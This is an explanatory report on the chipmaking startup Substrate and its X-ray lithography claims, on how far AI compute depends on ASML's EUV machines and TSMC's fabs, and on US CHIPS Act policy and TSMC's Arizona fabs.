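# Substrate and the politics of AI compute: the ASML chokepoint, US industrial policy and China

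## What is Substrate, and why was it presented as important for AI?

Substrate is a San Francisco company that is developing a machine that prints circuits on silicon and plans to build its own chip factories around it. James Proud and his brother Oliver founded it in 2022 and worked in secret until 28 October 2025, when they announced that their machine could match the finest printing of ASML's machines. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only such machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. Substrate also plans to compete with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures the processors that Nvidia and others design for artificial intelligence. Investors and journalists presented Substrate as important to American technology, including AI, before anyone outside the company had published a test of the machine.

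### How lithography makes a chip

A chip is a stack of dozens of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. A chip factory, or fab, builds the stack on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many chips at once. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist. A lithography machine then projects the image of a mask, the master copy of that layer's pattern, onto the film. A chemical bath removes part of the resist, and what remains shields the wafer while a plasma etches the gaps. *The Lithography Handbook* (Aslanyan, 2026) describes the patterns as smaller than a virus. A foundry is a company that makes chips that other firms design, as TSMC does for Nvidia.

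The wavelength of the light sets a limit on how fine the pattern can be. In a row of parallel lines, the pitch is the width of one line plus one space. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in a single exposure is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process that cannot fall below 0.25. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm) or longer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, use 13.5 nm. With an NA of 0.33 and a k₁ of about 0.34, the formula gives a half-pitch of 14 nm. That agrees with Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, who put the single-exposure limit of standard EUV at a pitch of about 28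 nm. ASML's newest machines, called High-NA EUV, raise the NA to 0.55. According to imec's *High NA EUV lithography*, the Belgian research centre used one in 2024 to print lines at a 16 nm pitch in a single exposure.

When a layer needs a finer pitch than one exposure allows, a fab uses multi-patterning, which adds steps. The fab can print and etch every second line and then print the lines in between, or it can deposit thin walls along the sides of the printed lines and use the walls as the pattern.

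Finer printing matters for AI because an AI chip consists largely of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Smaller features let a designer fit more of those units in the same area of silicon, and a smaller transistor generally uses less energy each time it switches, so the chip can do more calculations in total and per watt. Lithography now accounts for only part of that gain. Patel and colleagues say that further shrinking depends as much on materials and other process steps.

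### The announcement of October 2025

Investors had put more than $100 million into Substrate at a valuation above $1 billion. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, dates the round to the previous year. Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, led it, and the backers include General Catalyst and Valor Equity Partners. *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (Hutcheson, 2025), a note from the analysis firm TechInsights, also lists In-Q-Tel, which funds national security technology, and an investment fund of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Hutcheson calculates that the valuation was about one two-thousandth of the combined value of ASML and TSMC.

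Neither brother had made chips before. James Proud, the chief executive, came to Silicon Valley at 19 on a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who start companies outside university, and then ran Hello, a sleep-tracker maker that later closed. The chip expertise comes from the people they hired. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Substrate* (2025) lists scientists from the US national laboratories, among them co-creators of EUV, and engineers from TSMC, Applied Materials and other chip firms.

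Substrate's machine shortens the wavelength further, into the X-ray range. According to a spokesperson's description in Converge Digest's *Substrate Raises US $100M to Reinvigorate U.S. Chip Production* (2025), radio-frequency cavities accelerate pulses of electrons, which then pass through a series of strong magnets of alternating direction. The magnets bend the electrons' path back and forth, making the electrons emit intense bursts of light. Research laboratories have long made X-rays this way. IO+'s *Substrate emerges from stealth to take on ASML and TSMC* describes the light as passing through a tool the size of a car, whereas Patel and colleagues describe an accelerator on the scale of an entire fab. The two descriptions are consistent only if the car-sized tool does not include the accelerator.

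The company has disclosed very little else. It keeps the workings of the tool private, and Patel and colleagues give the fear of stolen trade secrets as the reason. According to The Edge Singapore, the company said it uses no outside lithography tools or intellectual property and has "no overlap with any other semiconductor company".

The underlying idea is old. Researchers at MIT made the first working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. It lost out because DUV kept improving and X-rays are hard to work with. Hardly any material bends or reflects them, and a bright, steady source has usually required a huge accelerator. The masks were an even harder problem. IEEE's *X-ray lithography* explains that the earlier systems used a mask the same size as the final pattern, on a thin membrane. Ordinary lithography shrinks the mask's image, along with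 any errors in it, but a full-size mask transfers its errors at full size. Outsiders cannot tell whether Substrate has avoided this problem or solved it.

Substrate also has an unusual business plan, which is to run the tool in its own American fabs rather than sell it. It wants to start production in 2028 and cut the cost of an advanced wafer from about $100,000 to about $10,000. Proud told the Financial Times that the plan might eventually require tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

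### Who called it important, and for what

The company's own case is about national strength. Burke's *Returning the United States to dominance in semiconductor fabrication* reproduces its three founding beliefs: the cost of making chips is out of control, the United States relies dangerously on suppliers it does not control, and only a new, more vertically integrated foundry (one that develops its own key tools as well as making chips) can restore American dominance. None of the three mentions AI. Proud did not rely on AI either when he told the Financial Times that ASML and TSMC hold "the two main choke points" of chipmaking. TechSpot, which relays the remark, also quotes his phrase "a glaringly scary dependence". Proud called the company "very ideological", meaning that it was committed to making advanced chips in volume on American soil.

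General Catalyst made a similar argument, citing economic growth, national security and competitiveness. It mentioned AI models once, alongside the cellphone in a list of things that need semiconductors. It also contrasted the nearly two decades EUV took to mature with the short time in which Substrate had "demonstrated its technological approach". The comparison flatters the firm's investment, because a technology can be demonstrated long before it is mature enough for fabs to adopt, as EUV was.

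Journalists gave AI more prominence. In *America Needs to Make Its Own Chips*, a Free Press article, Fischer (2025) listed AI labs first among the users of advanced chips, before defence systems and hospitals, and wrote that American "AI dominance" rests on chips made abroad. The New York Times opened its story with Proud explaining the technology to Vice President JD Vance in March 2025, and linked ASML's machine to both AI systems and weapons. osnium quotes the story in an industry forum post, *New startup, Substrate, looking to compete against ASML*. Reuters and the Wall Street Journal also covered the launch. Bloomberg's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) treated it mainly as a contest with two industrial giants, at "long odds".

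The claim that Substrate matters for AI is mostly an inference that others drew. AI needs the most advanced chips, and those chips depend on ASML's machines and TSMC's fabs, so a working alternative to either would matter a great deal. This reasoning is sound, but it applies to Substrate only if its technology works.

### What the printed samples show

Substrate has made little evidence public. heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* reported that the roughly 50-person company had released two microscope images and few technical details. Patel and colleagues give the fullest analysis of that material, and they also received some figures and saw one more image, of a dense structure. Their comparison appears below, with two High-NA EUV results added: the contact holes that imec printed in 2024, and the lines reported in Semiconductor Digest's *Imec achieves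 new milestones in single patterning High NA EUV lithography*.

| Measure | Substrate's figure | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | 12 nm | 10–11 nm, half the pitch needed |
| Line pitch | 36 nm (12 nm lines, 24 nm spaces) | 20–22 nm for the 2 nm to 1 nm nodes, per Patel and colleagues |
| Gap between the ends of two lines | 13 nm | 13 nm, at a 20 nm line pitch, per Semiconductor Digest |
| Pitch of contact holes | 30 nm | 24 nm, per imec |
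| Overlay (how well one layer aligns with the next) | 1.6 nm or less | about 0.9 nm on ASML's latest EUV machines |
| Variation in line width across the wafer | 0.25 nm | 0.7 nm on ASML's 3800E |

A node, such as 2 nm, is a generation of manufacturing; the number is a label and matches no dimension on the chip.

The pitch is the more important of the two line measurements because the optics determine how closely two lines can sit, whereas a process engineer can thin a line by adjusting the dose of light or the etch. Substrate's lines have a pitch of 36 nm, which is wider than the 28 nm that standard EUV already achieves in one exposure. Patel and colleagues still place the result in the High-NA class, and *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a similar assessment. Since the line pitch doesn't support that classification, it must rest on the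 narrow gap between line ends and the closely packed holes, which are impressive for one exposure. Substrate may also not have been trying for the tightest possible pitch in this sample.

Substrate's overlay error is clearly too large. A common rule of thumb is that the error should be no more than a tenth of the feature size, which here would be 1.0 to 1.2 nm. ASML's 0.9 nm also holds between different machines, which is harder to achieve than on a single machine, and Substrate has not made clear which of the two its own figure describes. Substrate's uniformity figure of 0.25 nm looks excellent, but Patel and colleagues point out that it is finer than the usual instruments can measure, which is a reason to trust it less than the other figures.

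Even perfect samples would leave most of the problem unsolved. A micrograph doesn't show throughput, the number of wafers a machine finishes in an hour, because it looks the same whether the exposure took a second or an hour. A picture of a few hundred features also can't establish yield, the share of chips that work, because each layer of a chip may contain billions of features and a single missing contact can ruin the chip.

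Shorter wavelengths make the yield problem worse. An EUV photon carries about 92 electronvolts and a photon at 6.5 nm about 190, so the same dose of energy contains roughly half as many photons. Relative random variation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of photons, so the exposure at 6.5 nm is about 44 percent noisier. Substrate has not published its wavelength, but any source with a shorter wavelength than EUV has this problem to some degree. The operator can compensate by raising the dose, which requires a slower exposure or a brighter source.

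Other difficulties appear only when a fab prints on top of real transistors. X-rays can pass through the resist and damage the thin insulating films underneath. They also knock loose electrons that travel through the resist and blur the pattern. Berkeley Lab (2022) reported that the newest tools could already form finer images than photoresists could reliably record. Etching the pattern into the wafer can later roughen lines that were clean in the resist. Patel and colleagues could not tell whether Substrate's dense sample showed a pattern in resist or one etched into the wafer.

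### The dispute over whether it works

The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, spoke in favour of Substrate. The company has exposed wafers through the national laboratories, so the director's support carries some weight, but it can't replace published measurements.

Patel and colleagues say they are hopeful but sceptical. They report that their outside contacts all describe the lithography tool as "legit", and they consider such a demonstration remarkable after two or three years of work. They also disclose that SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, but say the staff who did the technical analysis had no access to the confidential material. The relationship is still a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat. They are less optimistic than the company about timing. In the best case, they allow two years to mature the process, one for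 customers to design chips and one to reach volume production, which would take until late 2029. They describe even that as absurdly fast by the industry's standards.

Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, is more doubtful. Industry experts told Hutcheson that "They definitely have something", but Hutcheson thinks Substrate has only "part of a process step among thousands". EUV took 29 years to displace DUV in leading fabs, counting from Hutcheson's first involvement with it in 1988. Hutcheson adds that chipmakers have already chosen their tools, that the next opening for a new one comes in 2030, and that early production machines would need to be shipping now to meet it. This scheduling argument is weaker than the others because Substrate plans to use its tool in its own fabs and doesn't depend on other chipmakers' schedules. But that plan strengthens the point about the thousands of other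 steps, because Substrate can't leave them to customers as a company that sells tools can.

The harshest criticism came from an analyst at Fox Chapel Research, who likened Substrate to a fraud in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized* lists the analyst's reasons: the founders' lack of experience, the poor reception of their sleep tracker, photographs of a laboratory without recognisable lithography equipment, vague job advertisements, and sample patterns that the analyst considered elementary. Tom's Hardware agreed that the company's public material was thin. Its article includes no reply from Substrate.

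This is one analyst's opinion, based on circumstantial evidence that justifies demanding proof but does not show that anyone faked a sample. The complaint that Substrate gave no figures is also hard to square with the figures SemiAnalysis had published days earlier. The people with the closest view of the company think best of it, which could be because they know more or because they have a stake in it. Substrate could settle much of this by letting an independent laboratory measure its wafers, but its policy of secrecy makes that harder.

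### Developments in 2026

The best-documented news since Substrate's launch concerns its software. Before a fab prints a layer, engineers simulate how the light will spread and how the resist will respond, then distort the shapes on the mask so that the printed pattern comes out right. This process, called computational lithography, takes a lot of computing time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post from May, reported that Substrate had used the AlphaEvolve coding agent to make its simulation software several times faster, which allowed much larger simulations. The user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program and an automatic scoring test. Google's Gemini models then propose altered versions, the test scores each one, and the search continues towards better scores.

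In July, when Google opened the tool to all its cloud customers, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quoted Proud as saying that the work had shown "the potential of these models to design their future selves". Here Proud does make a direct claim about AI, that it helps to make the chips on which later AI will run, which is the reverse of the case made in October 2025. The evidence for this claim is modest. InfoQ (2026) noted that all of the performance figures in the announcement came from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. A faster simulation also doesn't show how well the machine prints, and its accuracy is limited by the measurements of real wafers behind it.

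News of the machine itself is harder to confirm. Simplify's *Substrate*, a company profile on a jobs site, reports that in 2026 the firm claimed to have printed lines at a 24 nm pitch in a single exposure and to have its own tool for 300 mm wafers, the size that advanced fabs use. Distill Intelligence's *Substrate highlights AlphaEvolve collaboration with Google DeepMind* mentions a demanding layer that the company simulated with the improved software and then printed in one exposure, but this automated digest confuses several firms called Substrate and deserves little trust. If the 24 nm figure is right, it is a real advance on 36 nm and beats the single-exposure limit of standard EUV, though it falls a little short of the 20 to 22 nm that the coming nodes need. In late 2026 the Simplify profile still listed total funding of $100 million and a 2028 date for first chips, with no revenue,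 named customers or independent verification.

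## How much does AI depend on ASML and TSMC, and what could another lithography tool add?

TSMC makes AI processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and it prints the chips' finest layers with ASML's EUV machines. A second foundry would reduce the dependence on TSMC, but it would still depend on ASML if it bought the same machines.

### Where the two companies stand

ASML's results show that AI now drives much of its business. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, reports third-quarter net income of €4.96 billion on sales of €11.7 billion. In January ASML (2026) forecast sales of €34 billion to €39 billion for the year, and by October it expected €44 billion to €45 billion. Its 2025 sales were €32.7 billion. EUV accounted for €3.8 billion of ASML's €6.6 billion in new-system sales in the second quarter, according to the call transcript in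 StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

ASML can build only a small number of EUV machines a year. In July ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines. It plans 30 percent more for 2027, or about 85, and is studying another 30 percent for 2028, which would make about 110. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reports a similar figure for 2028 from JPMorgan analysts who had met ASML's finance chief. In October the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers are already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

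In October 2025 Patel and colleagues put the price of a standard EUV machine at $225 million and a High-NA machine at $400 million. ASML's own figures suggest a higher average price for 2026. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts EUV sales at €11.6 billion in 2025, and ASML expects them to grow by over 45 percent in 2026. Spread over 65 machines, 2026 sales would average about €260 million ($290 million) each, though the few High-NA machines in the total raise that average somewhat.

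AI chip designers are queuing for TSMC's 3 nm wafers, which shows how much they depend on the company. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that Nvidia is now TSMC's largest customer. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia will have around 70 percent or more of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. Google and Amazon need the same node for their own AI chips. In Patel's reconstruction, Google realised late in 2025 that it needed more capacity, and TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find another 5 to 10 percent for 2026.

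AI chip designers have few alternatives to TSMC. Seven of the largest American companies depend almost completely on its Taiwanese fabs for nearly $2 trillion of annual revenue, according to Patel and colleagues. They wrote in 2025 that Intel had not delivered a competitive leading node in a decade and that Samsung was further behind. Intel has since made progress. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel now ships some Core Ultra processors with certain layers printed on High-NA machines, at yields that match standard EUV. But these are Intel's own processors, so they don't give Nvidia or Google another place to make AI chips.

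### Why ASML can't expand quickly

Patel divides an EUV machine into four main modules, each with its own slow supply chain. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source, which releases droplets of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third excites the tin until it emits EUV light.

The optics come mainly from the German company Carl Zeiss. Each machine uses about 18 mirrors, each made of many extremely thin layers. A defect in one layer or a slight error of curvature spoils the image. ASML needs nearly 1,200 mirrors to build 65 machines a year, and would need about 2,000 to build 110. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and new staff take a long time to train.

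The other two modules are the reticle stage, which holds the mask (or reticle), and the wafer stage. ASML gets the reticle stage from Connecticut and the wafer stage from Europe. During an exposure the two stages move in opposite directions, accelerating at about nine times gravity, while the light scans a field of 26 by 33 millimetres. They then stop, shift to the next field and repeat. They have to stay aligned to roughly a nanometre throughout.

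ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, and rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Patel puts the total above ten thousand when the suppliers' own suppliers are included.

Caution also slows expansion. Chip companies have seen earlier booms end badly, and Patel says that each firm in the chain plans for somewhat less than its customers want. Events in 2026 suggest that this caution was a large part of the problem. In March, Patel expected ASML to make 80 machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. ASML's current plans would reach that level in 2028, and StatementDog's summary of the July call says the increase requires no new clean rooms. ASML also began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September. It can therefore grow faster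 than Patel thought, though its customers' forecasts have grown faster still. Nordqvist notes that ASML also bears the risk that those forecasts will change before it delivers the machines.

### How many machines a gigawatt needs

The industry measures AI data centres by the electrical power they draw. Patel works out how many EUV machines it takes to make one gigawatt of chips in a year, based on Rubin, the Nvidia generation due in late 2026. An exposure pass is one trip of a whole wafer through a lithography machine.

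| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic and memory (DRAM) | 6,000 and 170,000 | no separate figures | about 0.9 million |
| All wafers | 231,000 | | about 2 million |

Even if each 5 nm wafer needed 20 passes, that would leave between four and five passes for each memory wafer. Memory matters because there are so many memory wafers.

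Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this up to 3.5 machines per gigawatt. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines, and Patel adds yearly deliveries that rise from 70 in 2026 to 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700. Dividing by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year. Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030.

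The figure of 200 gigawatts is an upper limit because it assumes that every machine makes chips for AI rather than for phones or ordinary computers. It also counts machines delivered during 2030 as if they had run all year. Without those, about 600 machines remain, enough for about 170 gigawatts.

ASML's newer plans change the total surprisingly little. Deliveries of 65, 85 and then 110 machines a year would bring the stock to about 750 in 2030, enough for 215 gigawatts. Growth of 30 percent a year until 2030 would bring it to roughly 860 machines, enough for 245 gigawatts. Fabs already own a large part of the stock, so extra deliveries take years to make much difference.

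Throughput matters more, because the ceiling rises in direct proportion to it. At 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the same number of machines would support about 267 gigawatts instead of 200. Patel deliberately leaves out such improvements to keep the calculation simple, but also says that ASML is raising the power of the light source from 500 watts towards 1,000. ASML also sells upgrades for installed machines, and service and upgrades together brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter. A fixed 75 wafers an hour is therefore the weakest assumption in the calculation, and it makes the ceiling too low.

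The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, raised a different objection, that if EUV runs short, chipmakers could go back to 7 nm fabs, which can manage with DUV. Dylan Patel replied that older chips perform worse on large models than their raw speed suggests. A large model runs on many chips at once. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, but between chips at about one terabyte a second and between racks at about a tenth of that. When each chip does fewer calculations, more data has to move over these slower connections. As an example, Dylan Patel said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can outperform the older Hopper chips about twentyfold on some models. But he also said that both generations use the same process node, so the improvement came from better design and networking, without finer lithography. A modern chip designed for 7 nm could recover some of the loss, and he accepts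 that a bad enough shortage might make such chips worthwhile.

### Which shortage comes first

In Patel's view, the main limit for 2026 and 2027 is clean rooms, the dust-free halls where fabs install their machines, and not yet EUV. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. New ones take about two years to build, so little new space will open before late 2027 or 2028. Memory prices had tripled by March 2026, and memory accounted for about 30 percent of the largest technology companies' capital spending.

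Power and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit) held AI back in earlier years. Patel expects both to matter less because they are quicker to expand. Amazon has built a data centre in eight months, whereas a fab takes two to three years. He therefore expects EUV to be the tightest limit from 2028 or 2029.

ASML's warning about 2027 shows that customers want more machines than they can get, but it doesn't necessarily bring that date forward, because some of those machines couldn't be used until there was a fab to put them in. ASML expects its system sales to memory makers to grow by over 75 percent in 2026, against over 25 percent for advanced logic, partly because memory makers are replacing multi-patterning with single EUV exposures. Logic and memory makers now compete for the same machines. 3D DRAM, a new kind of memory that stacks its cells in layers,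 could reverse the trend around the end of the decade by storing far more bits per EUV pass. If it halved memory's share of the passes, the ceiling would rise by about a quarter.

### What Substrate could add to the supply

Substrate would ease the shortage by making logic wafers that ASML's machines would otherwise print. The 3 nm wafers account for 1.1 million of the 2 million lithography passes needed for a gigawatt of AI compute. If Substrate makes only logic chips and doesn't sell its tool, it would not directly reduce the rest. Even if it printed every 3 nm wafer in the world, each gigawatt would still need about 1.5 ASML machines, mostly for memory. Substrate would also help memory makers indirectly, because ASML could sell them the machines that logic fabs no longer needed.

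Substrate has not published its tool's throughput, so its potential contribution cannot be calculated. Making the logic chips for one gigawatt a year requires 55,000 finished wafers, or about 4,600 a month. The number of passes through the tool is also uncertain. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 patterned layers, of which EUV prints only 20, but Patel and colleagues quote Substrate's claim that its tool can affordably print all of them. Doing so would take up to 3.85 million passes a year, though eliminating multi-patterning would reduce that number. At 90 percent availability, 3.85 million passes would require six or seven machines running at 75 wafers an hour, or nearly 50 running at 10 wafers an hour.

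A real estimate of the capacity Substrate could add would need the tool's hourly output at a dose that gives acceptable yield, the share of time it runs, the number of passes per wafer, the yield itself, and the number of tools Substrate can build in a year. If several tools share one accelerator, its reliability also matters, because a fault would stop them all.

The accelerator may also limit how fast Substrate can grow. Substrate might avoid ASML's supply chain but end up creating another slow one. In March, Patel thought any replacement for EUV by 2030 was very unlikely to be simple and easy to scale. Patel said accelerator-based lithography could be a big disruption, but called the accelerators very complicated to build.

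Another American startup, xLight, is developing an accelerator that would supply EUV light to as many as 20 ASML machines at once, replacing their tin-droplet sources. Patel and colleagues expect a smaller improvement from it, since stage speed and mirror heating would soon become the new limits. But xLight plans to sell to existing fabs, so memory makers could benefit too. Substrate could reach memory makers only by selling its tool, and Patel and colleagues think ASML would be in serious trouble if Substrate did sell it.

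### How far the cost of a wafer could fall

Substrate has promised to cut the cost of a wafer from $100,000 to $10,000, and has also claimed that its wafers will cost half as much as existing ones. Both claims can be true because the $100,000 is a projection and today's price is much lower. Patel and colleagues say that one EUV machine can produce more than $650 million of finished wafers a year. At 590,000 passes a year and 20 passes per wafer, that is about 29,500 wafers at roughly $22,000 each. This estimate is rough because it combines figures that SemiAnalysis gave on two occasions, but it is good enough for a comparison.

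| Case | Approximate cost of a wafer |
|---|---|
| Present price | $22,000 |
| 25 percent saving, as SemiAnalysis modelled | $16,500 |
| Lithography free, all else unchanged | $15,400 |
| Half the present price, as Substrate claims | $11,000 |
| Substrate's target | $10,000 |

Measured this way, the target would cut today's price by a little more than half, and the two claims nearly agree. Patel and colleagues overstate the cut when they describe the target as a tenth of the existing cost.

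Halving the price is still ambitious. Lithography makes up about 30 percent of the cost of an advanced logic wafer, so even if it were free, the other 70 percent would remain. Those other costs would then have to fall by more than a quarter to halve the total, and by a factor of seven to cut it tenfold. Single exposures would help somewhat by removing the extra steps of multi-patterning. The rest would have to come from cheaper equipment for the other steps, cheaper buildings and materials, less labour, or a smaller profit margin than TSMC's.

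The 25 percent saving comes from SemiAnalysis's detailed model of a 5 nm-class process under the most favourable assumptions. Patel and colleagues expect a similar saving at 2 nm. The saving depends on a cheap tool, and they estimate the price of Substrate's at around $40 million, a tenth of the price of a High-NA tool. ASML replies that High-NA will also cost less than multi-patterning once it matures, and Intel's use of it in production partly supports this. Low yield could cancel Substrate's saving. If a wafer costs 25 percent less but only 60 percent of its chips work, each working chip costs as much as one from a full-price wafer with an 80 percent yield.

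AI would benefit more from a larger supply of wafers than from cheaper ones. The 55,000 logic wafers needed for a gigawatt of AI capacity cost about $1.2 billion at present prices, while Patel estimates the total cost of that gigawatt at about $50 billion. Halving the wafer price would save little more than 1 percent of that total. Even at $100,000 each, the wafers would make up only 11 percent of it. If Substrate's economics work, they would help AI mainly by making more fabs affordable.

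### When the wafers could arrive

Substrate's 2028 date fits outside estimates better if it refers to the first chips. Patel and colleagues report that the company wants the first tape-outs, when customers hand over finished designs for manufacture, as soon as 2028. Their four-year best case also puts tape-outs in late 2028, with volume production a year later. Volume production in 2028 would be at least a year ahead of even that best case.

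A fab also usually takes two to three years to build, so one begun in December 2026 would be ready between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. The history of EUV suggests a longer wait. Patel says ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to reach mass production. If Substrate took as long after its 2025 demonstration, it would reach mass production in 2030 at the earliest. By then, according to Patel's forecast, the shortage of EUV machines would already have been limiting AI for a year or two.

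## What has the United States done to bring chipmaking home, and where does Substrate fit?

The federal government began funding a revival of American chipmaking with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, three years before Substrate appeared in public. The act set aside money for chip factories and research. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, set a goal of making about a fifth of the world's leading-edge logic chips in the United States by 2030, up from almost none. The Trump administration has kept the programme since 2025 but changed its terms, taking shares in companies and pressing foreign firms to invest.

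### What the CHIPS Act pays for

The CHIPS Act provides $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. Companies can also claim a tax credit worth 35 percent of what they invest in chip plants, up from 25 percent originally. The Department of Commerce considers the expected credit when it sets the size of a grant.

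Commerce normally pays a grant in stages, each time the company proves it has met a milestone such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum output. If the company fails to finish the whole project by a final date, Commerce can demand the earlier payments back.

By mid-July 2026 the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects, or 89 percent of the $35.5 billion available. It had paid out $13.1 billion by April, or 42 percent of the awards made by then. That percentage overstates construction progress, because $7.9 billion of the payments went to Intel, mostly under special terms agreed in 2025. Excluding Intel, the department had paid about $5.2 billion of the $23.3 billion awarded, or 22 percent. The other companies had met 24 milestones, all by their contractual deadlines, and had 125 still to meet.

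### From grants to shares and tariffs

In August 2025 the Commerce Department rewrote Intel's award. The government received 9.9 percent of Intel's shares, then worth $8.9 billion, and removed every milestone Intel had not yet reached. Under the new terms, a project counts as complete once Intel has spent the amount of the grant on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce immediately declared all six projects complete. The government now owns shares that may rise in value, but it can no longer withhold money if the fabs fall behind.

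Commerce has since made equity a usual condition of its awards, and it now considers how much stock a company offers when deciding an award's size. Mayer Brown's *CHIPS Act Funding Opportunities* (2026) describes a shift in funding from fabs towards their supply chain. Seven of the nine projects that Commerce added between August 2025 and July 2026 concern materials such as magnets and refined metals.

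The research programme changed more, with Commerce cancelling awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided. The largest was $7.4 billion for Natcast, a nonprofit that ran a new national semiconductor centre. Commerce said officials had set up Natcast illegally. Cancelling the award also ended the EUV Accelerator, an $825 million facility where companies and universities would have shared lithography equipment. Commerce now funds individual companies in return for equity. GAO found that Commerce lost at least two years of planning by making the change, and had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements.

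Trump also used the threat of tariffs. In August 2025 he announced a 100 percent tariff on imported chips that exempted companies building in the United States. A January 2026 trade agreement with Taiwan offered tariff relief to Taiwanese chipmakers that build in the United States. TSMC had already added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in March 2025, bringing the total to $165 billion, according to SemiWiki's *TSMC plans 3nm mass production at US Arizona fab in 2027*. TSMC added another $100 billion in July 2026.

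It is hard to say how much of this the pressure achieved, because demand also gave TSMC a reason to build. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, thanked federal, state and city governments but justified the new fabs by the needs of American customers. Wei also said the schedule would depend on the market. The $265 billion is therefore a plan that TSMC can slow down, and it does not yet count as capacity.

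### What the American fabs make

TSMC starts each new node in Taiwan, a practice that Taiwan's government supports, and brings it to Arizona later.

| TSMC node | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 2022 | late 2024 |
| 3 nm | late 2022 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| 2 nm | late 2025 | before 2030 (planned) |

TSMC's first Arizona fab has yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the Arizona Technology Council. The second is complete, and TSMC is installing its equipment. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January that TSMC had moved production there from 2028 to the second half of 2027. In October, *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) gave the date as the third quarter of 2027. A third fab is under construction and will make 2 nm chips and a refinement of them called A16.

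The money announced in July 2026 is for Arizona fabs at 2 nm and below, so the claim by Patel and colleagues in October 2025 that TSMC would not build its most advanced nodes there now looks too strong. But TSMC plans to start volume production of its next node, A14, in 2028, so Arizona will probably still be a generation behind when its 2 nm fabs open. TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad.

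Figures for volume are much less reliable than the dates. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, an undated facility profile, gives the second fab a target of 50,000 wafers a month, 30,000 of them at 3 nm. If that is right, and all the 3 nm wafers went to AI, they would supply the logic for about 6.5 gigawatts of AI chips a year, at Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. That is about a third of what Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. The memory would have to come from other factories.

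Intel both develops and manufactures its processes in the United States. Its 18A node, a rival to TSMC's 2 nm, went into mass production in Arizona in October 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog analysis, estimates that the 18A line can reach about 40,000 wafers a month and that TSMC will have around 90,000 a month at 2 nm by the end of 2026. Other estimates for TSMC are as high as 140,000.

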